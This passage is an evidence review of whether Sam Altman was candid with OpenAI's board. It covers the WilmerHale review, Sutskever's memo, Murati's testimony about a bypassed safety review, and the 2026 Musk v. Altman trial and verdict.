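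Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist within days of the two women's article and did not accept their claims. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. This is first-hand evidence from experienced people, but it concerns a period when Altman had just lost his job over his candor and had good reason to be careful. It also doesn't show what he told a different board in 2022.

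### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023, WilmerHale took on the inquiry promised in the deal for Altman's return. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the same deal, made up the special committee that chose the firm and received its findings. A damning result would have reopened the crisis they had come in to end. That is a reason to want to see the findings in full, though it doesn't make the two men dishonest.

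The firm reviewed the events around the removal of Altman and Brockman. According to OpenAI's published summary, the lawyers held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had led to his dismissal. They also found that the board's announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons, and that the directors had not expected to destabilize the company. But they found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The lawyers concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". On 8 March 2024 the new board declared its full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

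The summary's finding that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" seems to contradict Toner and McCauley, who both complain about what Altman told them about safety reviews. The two accounts can both be true if the directors did not think GPT-4 was dangerous but did think they were getting false reports about how OpenAI checked it. Taylor and Summers relied on this finding in their Economist reply, but it rebuts a claim that a dangerous product forced the board to act, which was not quite what Toner and McCauley had written.

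OpenAI has published no report beyond the summary. In April 2026 Farrow and Marantz wrote in The New Yorker that the findings had never been put in writing and that many current and former employees were shocked at how little the company disclosed. Farrow discussed this on The Verge's podcast Decoder, in the episode *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, and noted that the departing directors had insisted on an inquiry. According to thezvi's summary, the article also says that the review concentrated on possible crimes, and thezvi concludes that the review was "mostly fake". Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the episode was the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened.

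"Mostly fake" is too strong a description of a review that included dozens of interviews. The published summary also describes a wider scope than the magazine does, saying that WilmerHale evaluated the management and governance issues people had brought to the old board, as well as others its lawyers identified. But without a report, outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the lawyers examined any of these issues. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the results, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie".

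The summary does not discuss any specific statement by Altman. It leaves open whether he told the directors that the safety body had approved all three GPT-4 features, what he knew about the Indian test and when, why he did not disclose his ownership of the fund, and what he told Sutskever about McCauley. The phrase "did not mandate removal" also does not mean that he was honest with the board. A board with broad discretion may keep a chief executive who has misled it if it thinks losing him would be worse, and by March 2024 OpenAI's directors had already seen the consequences of removing Altman.

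## What have Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati said, including under oath?

The remarks by Sutskever and Murati that the archive quoted in June 2025 were second-hand. The journalist Karen Hao had reported them in an Atlantic article adapted from her book *Empire of AI*. According to Fortune (2025), Murati told staff in 2023 that she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Sutskever told three board members that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. Hao had interviewed more than 90 current and former employees, so she could compare many accounts, but readers could not tell who had relayed these remarks to her.

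The archive also used a December 2023 Washington Post report that a small number of senior leaders had complained to the board that autumn that Altman was psychologically abusive and set employees against one another. The Post didn't name the leaders, and its sources were people familiar with the board's thinking.

Sutskever and Murati have since answered questions under oath. They confirmed much of what these reports said, but it also emerged that a large part of Sutskever's case against Altman had come from Murati.

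### Sutskever's memo

Lawyers in Musk v. Altman questioned Sutskever in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he was discussing Altman with the independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination."

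Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He sent the board a separate memo criticizing Brockman.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it didn't seem feasible until several directors left the board in 2023 and most of those remaining were not "obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), which covers his trial testimony of 11 May 2026, reports that he collected evidence throughout that year. This is probably a loose summary. In his deposition, he said that he had thought about removal for a year but gathered the supporting screenshots after the directors asked for them, which makes his actions seem less calculated.

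Some of Sutskever's doubts went back to 2017. While the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, he and Brockman wrote to Altman that they did not "trust his judgments" in the process. They also asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it affected his political goals. Altman testified that he had been thinking of running for governor of California, The Mendocino Voice reported.

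### What Sutskever saw himself

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever where the memo's claims had come from. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She was also his source for the claim that Altman had set her and Daniela Amodei, a former OpenAI executive, against each other. She told him, too, that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors", which she had heard from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The claim had passed through at least three people by the time the directors read it in the memo, so the memo does not independently support the disputed story of Altman's departure from Y Combinator.

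The memo suggested several colleagues the directors might want to talk to. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had contacted them, and he had not spoken to the people Eddy asked him about. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had fully believed Murati. Nothing since had changed his view, but he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He also said the process that led to the dismissal was rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience.

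Eddy was working for the defense and had a strong incentive to make the memo look like gossip, but her questions did show that the directors could have checked many of its claims by spending a few days talking to the people it named.

Sutskever saw some of the conduct himself. He testified that Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Eddy asked if he had perceived that as lying, but Sutskever's lawyer objected and he never answered. Sutskever also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the conditions of Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, who wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever felt that these conditions were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright.

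Altman's description of himself as a conflict avoider fits both episodes. Putting off an answer to Amodei is a weakness in a manager, but it isn't a lie. Telling two senior scientists incompatible things is worse, because each will make plans based on what he was told.

Sutskever thought Toner's October 2023 paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he told Altman or others that he supported removing her from the board.

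The New Yorker investigation by Farrow and Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews, confidential memos and other internal documents, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. It described roughly 70 pages of material compiled by Sutskever, while the memo the lawyers had in the deposition was 52 pages long. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) notes that the 70 pages dealt with both Altman and Brockman. The figures agree if the separate memo on Brockman was a little under 20 pages. This explanation is inferred only from the page counts, but it is more likely than a second, longer file on Altman.

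Farrow and Marantz read the memos themselves, so readers don't have to rely on anonymous recollections of what Sutskever wrote. They also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, who wrote critically of Altman and now runs Anthropic, a direct competitor. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". "Alleged" is appropriate because the memos are good evidence of what Sutskever and Amodei believed, but Sutskever's are no better evidence of what Altman did than the sources behind them.

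Four days after signing the document that dismissed Altman, Sutskever signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. At the trial, he said he signed it to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He had not expected the staff to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

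In his deposition, Sutskever said OpenAI's executives told the directors that weekend that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but his answer at that point was "definitely" no. The directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, though he recalled the other directors being a lot more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

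So he could sign without taking back anything in the memo. He had concluded that Altman should go, then found that removing him might destroy OpenAI. His public regret at the time for his "participation in the board's actions" is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

Sutskever has little to gain financially from damaging Altman during a lawsuit that could break up OpenAI. At the trial he put his stake in the company at about $7 billion, and in the deposition he said OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He does run a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, but he wrote the memo before he founded it.

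### Murati and the safety review

On 6 May 2026, the jury watched a video of Murati's deposition. Sutskever's memo had listed her clearest example under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The DSB is the deployment safety board, and Jason is Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

Murati confirmed the outline of what Hagey had reported, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). She testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She checked with Kwon, and what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review. Asked if Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it, she said, "No." Eddy's questions to Sutskever identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo,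 which supports Hagey's version of the incident over the reports that placed it in India.

Murati's testimony about this incident is stronger evidence than most of the memo, because she heard from both Altman and Kwon herself. McCauley's testimony adds little, since she probably learned of the incident from Murati or Sutskever. But Murati could testify only that the two accounts conflicted, because she couldn't know what Kwon had told Altman earlier. Since GPT-4 Turbo was a new version of an existing model, a lawyer might have said something tentative about whether it needed a fresh review, and Altman might then have repeated that as a decision. Kwon could say whether any such conversation took place, and if none did, an innocent explanation would be very hard to find.

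It is also unclear whether Altman wanted to avoid the review. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed it, Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time but realized in hindsight that he hadn't known. Murati checked, so the false assurance did not stop the review, but a safety procedure shouldn't depend on one executive doubting what the chief executive tells her.

The lawyers also asked Murati whether, by autumn 2023, she had perceived Altman as not being candid with her. After a very long pause, she said, "Not always." She said yes when asked whether he had undermined her as chief technology officer and whether he had pitted executives against one another. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, took these answers from a post by a reporter following the trial.

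Murati said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She had a very hard job in a complex organization and wanted him "to lead, and lead with clarity". Under oath, she mostly described disorder, which somewhat changes how the remark in Hao's reporting reads. Out of context, discomfort about Altman "leading us to AGI" suggests a fear that he would build something dangerous. The two concerns are somewhat related, because someone who can't get a reliable answer from him about a product launch might reasonably not want him in charge of a far more powerful technology.

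A document from 30 September 2022 supports her account. Field reported that Murati used it to list her complaints about Altman's management, and apparently shared them with him. She wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" caused chaos, and that Altman would tell her a person or team was failing while also saying he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to bring concerns to her directly so that she would not have to "find out from others". She also objected to his view that it didn't matter how they reached a target of $100 million in revenue.

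Murati wrote this more than a year before Altman's dismissal, so she did not invent her complaints for the board or for Musk's lawsuit. The reported passages describe an impatient boss who kept changing priorities and went behind her back. They don't accuse him of lying, a charge that appears only in the later material.

Yet when the board dismissed Altman, Murati worked to bring him back. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her messages from that weekend support this: she asked Nadella for a public statement of support because she feared losing researchers "to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk). Field thinks that Murati's documents mostly confuse her own story, but they are less confusing if she had serious complaints about Altman and still thought his sudden removal was worse.

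Murati also has a competing interest, because she left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. This is a reason for some caution about how she describes Altman now, but it can't explain what she wrote in 2022.

### Altman under cross-examination

Altman testified on 12 May. Molo began by asking him if he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. Reports differ on his answer when Molo asked if the jury should believe him. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that he said it should, while WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* quotes him as saying "That's up to them."

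When asked if he always told the truth, Altman replied, "I'm sure there are some times ..." (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Almost anyone would have to give that answer under oath, so it isn't much of an admission. But he denied telling lies to advance his business interests and said he did not think he had misled people he did business with. He acknowledged having heard people call him a liar and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

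Molo then went through the testimony of Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. This was a poor answer, because Murati's video had been shown in the same courtroom six days earlier, and a detailed reply to her story about the legal department would have helped him far more than a general denial. He may have been following ordinary legal advice not to accept a hostile lawyer's summary of someone else's testimony, and WIRED reported that he asked Molo to cite specific passages.

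Molo also raised an accusation that Altman had lied about Loopt's number of daily active users. This is more specific than the old complaint about "deceptive" behavior there, but it came from a lawyer questioning a witness. During this part of the cross-examination, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence".

Altman answered questions about his investments more clearly. He testified that he owned nearly $2 billion of Helion and $600 million of Stripe. Helion is a nuclear fusion company that has agreed to sell energy to OpenAI if its technology works. Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and recused himself where appropriate.

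The House oversight committee had asked about the same subject four days earlier. In his letter of 8 May, Comer cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, at a price that would have increased Helion's value more than sixfold. If the report is right, recusal would not fully answer the concern, because an executive can promote a deal before recusing himself from the vote. Comer requested records going back to 2015 and set a deadline of 22 May. The letter relies on press reports and contains no finding that Altman did anything wrong.

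### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed, but she accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains.

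The jurors did not rule on Altman's honesty either. Musk's lawyers had attacked Altman's credibility because his word mattered to their case, but the legal claims were about a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A juror could have found that the three-year limit had passed whether or not they believed him. The finding was about dates, so it doesn't support the claim by OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, that it confirmed the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

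Savitt had a point about Musk's motives. Musk owned a competing AI company, had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI and was asking the court to remove Altman. He had called Altman a "liar" and a "swindler", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Days before the trial, he texted Brockman that Brockman and Altman would soon "be the most hated men in America". Musk's lawyers had good reason to show the jury the worst of what Altman's former colleagues said about him. But Sutskever and Murati had formed their views of Altman before Musk filed the lawsuit, and neither sided with Musk in the fight over OpenAI.

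Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff promised to appeal. Even if the appeal succeeds, another jury could decide the charitable trust claim without deciding whether Altman lied to Murati about the safety review.
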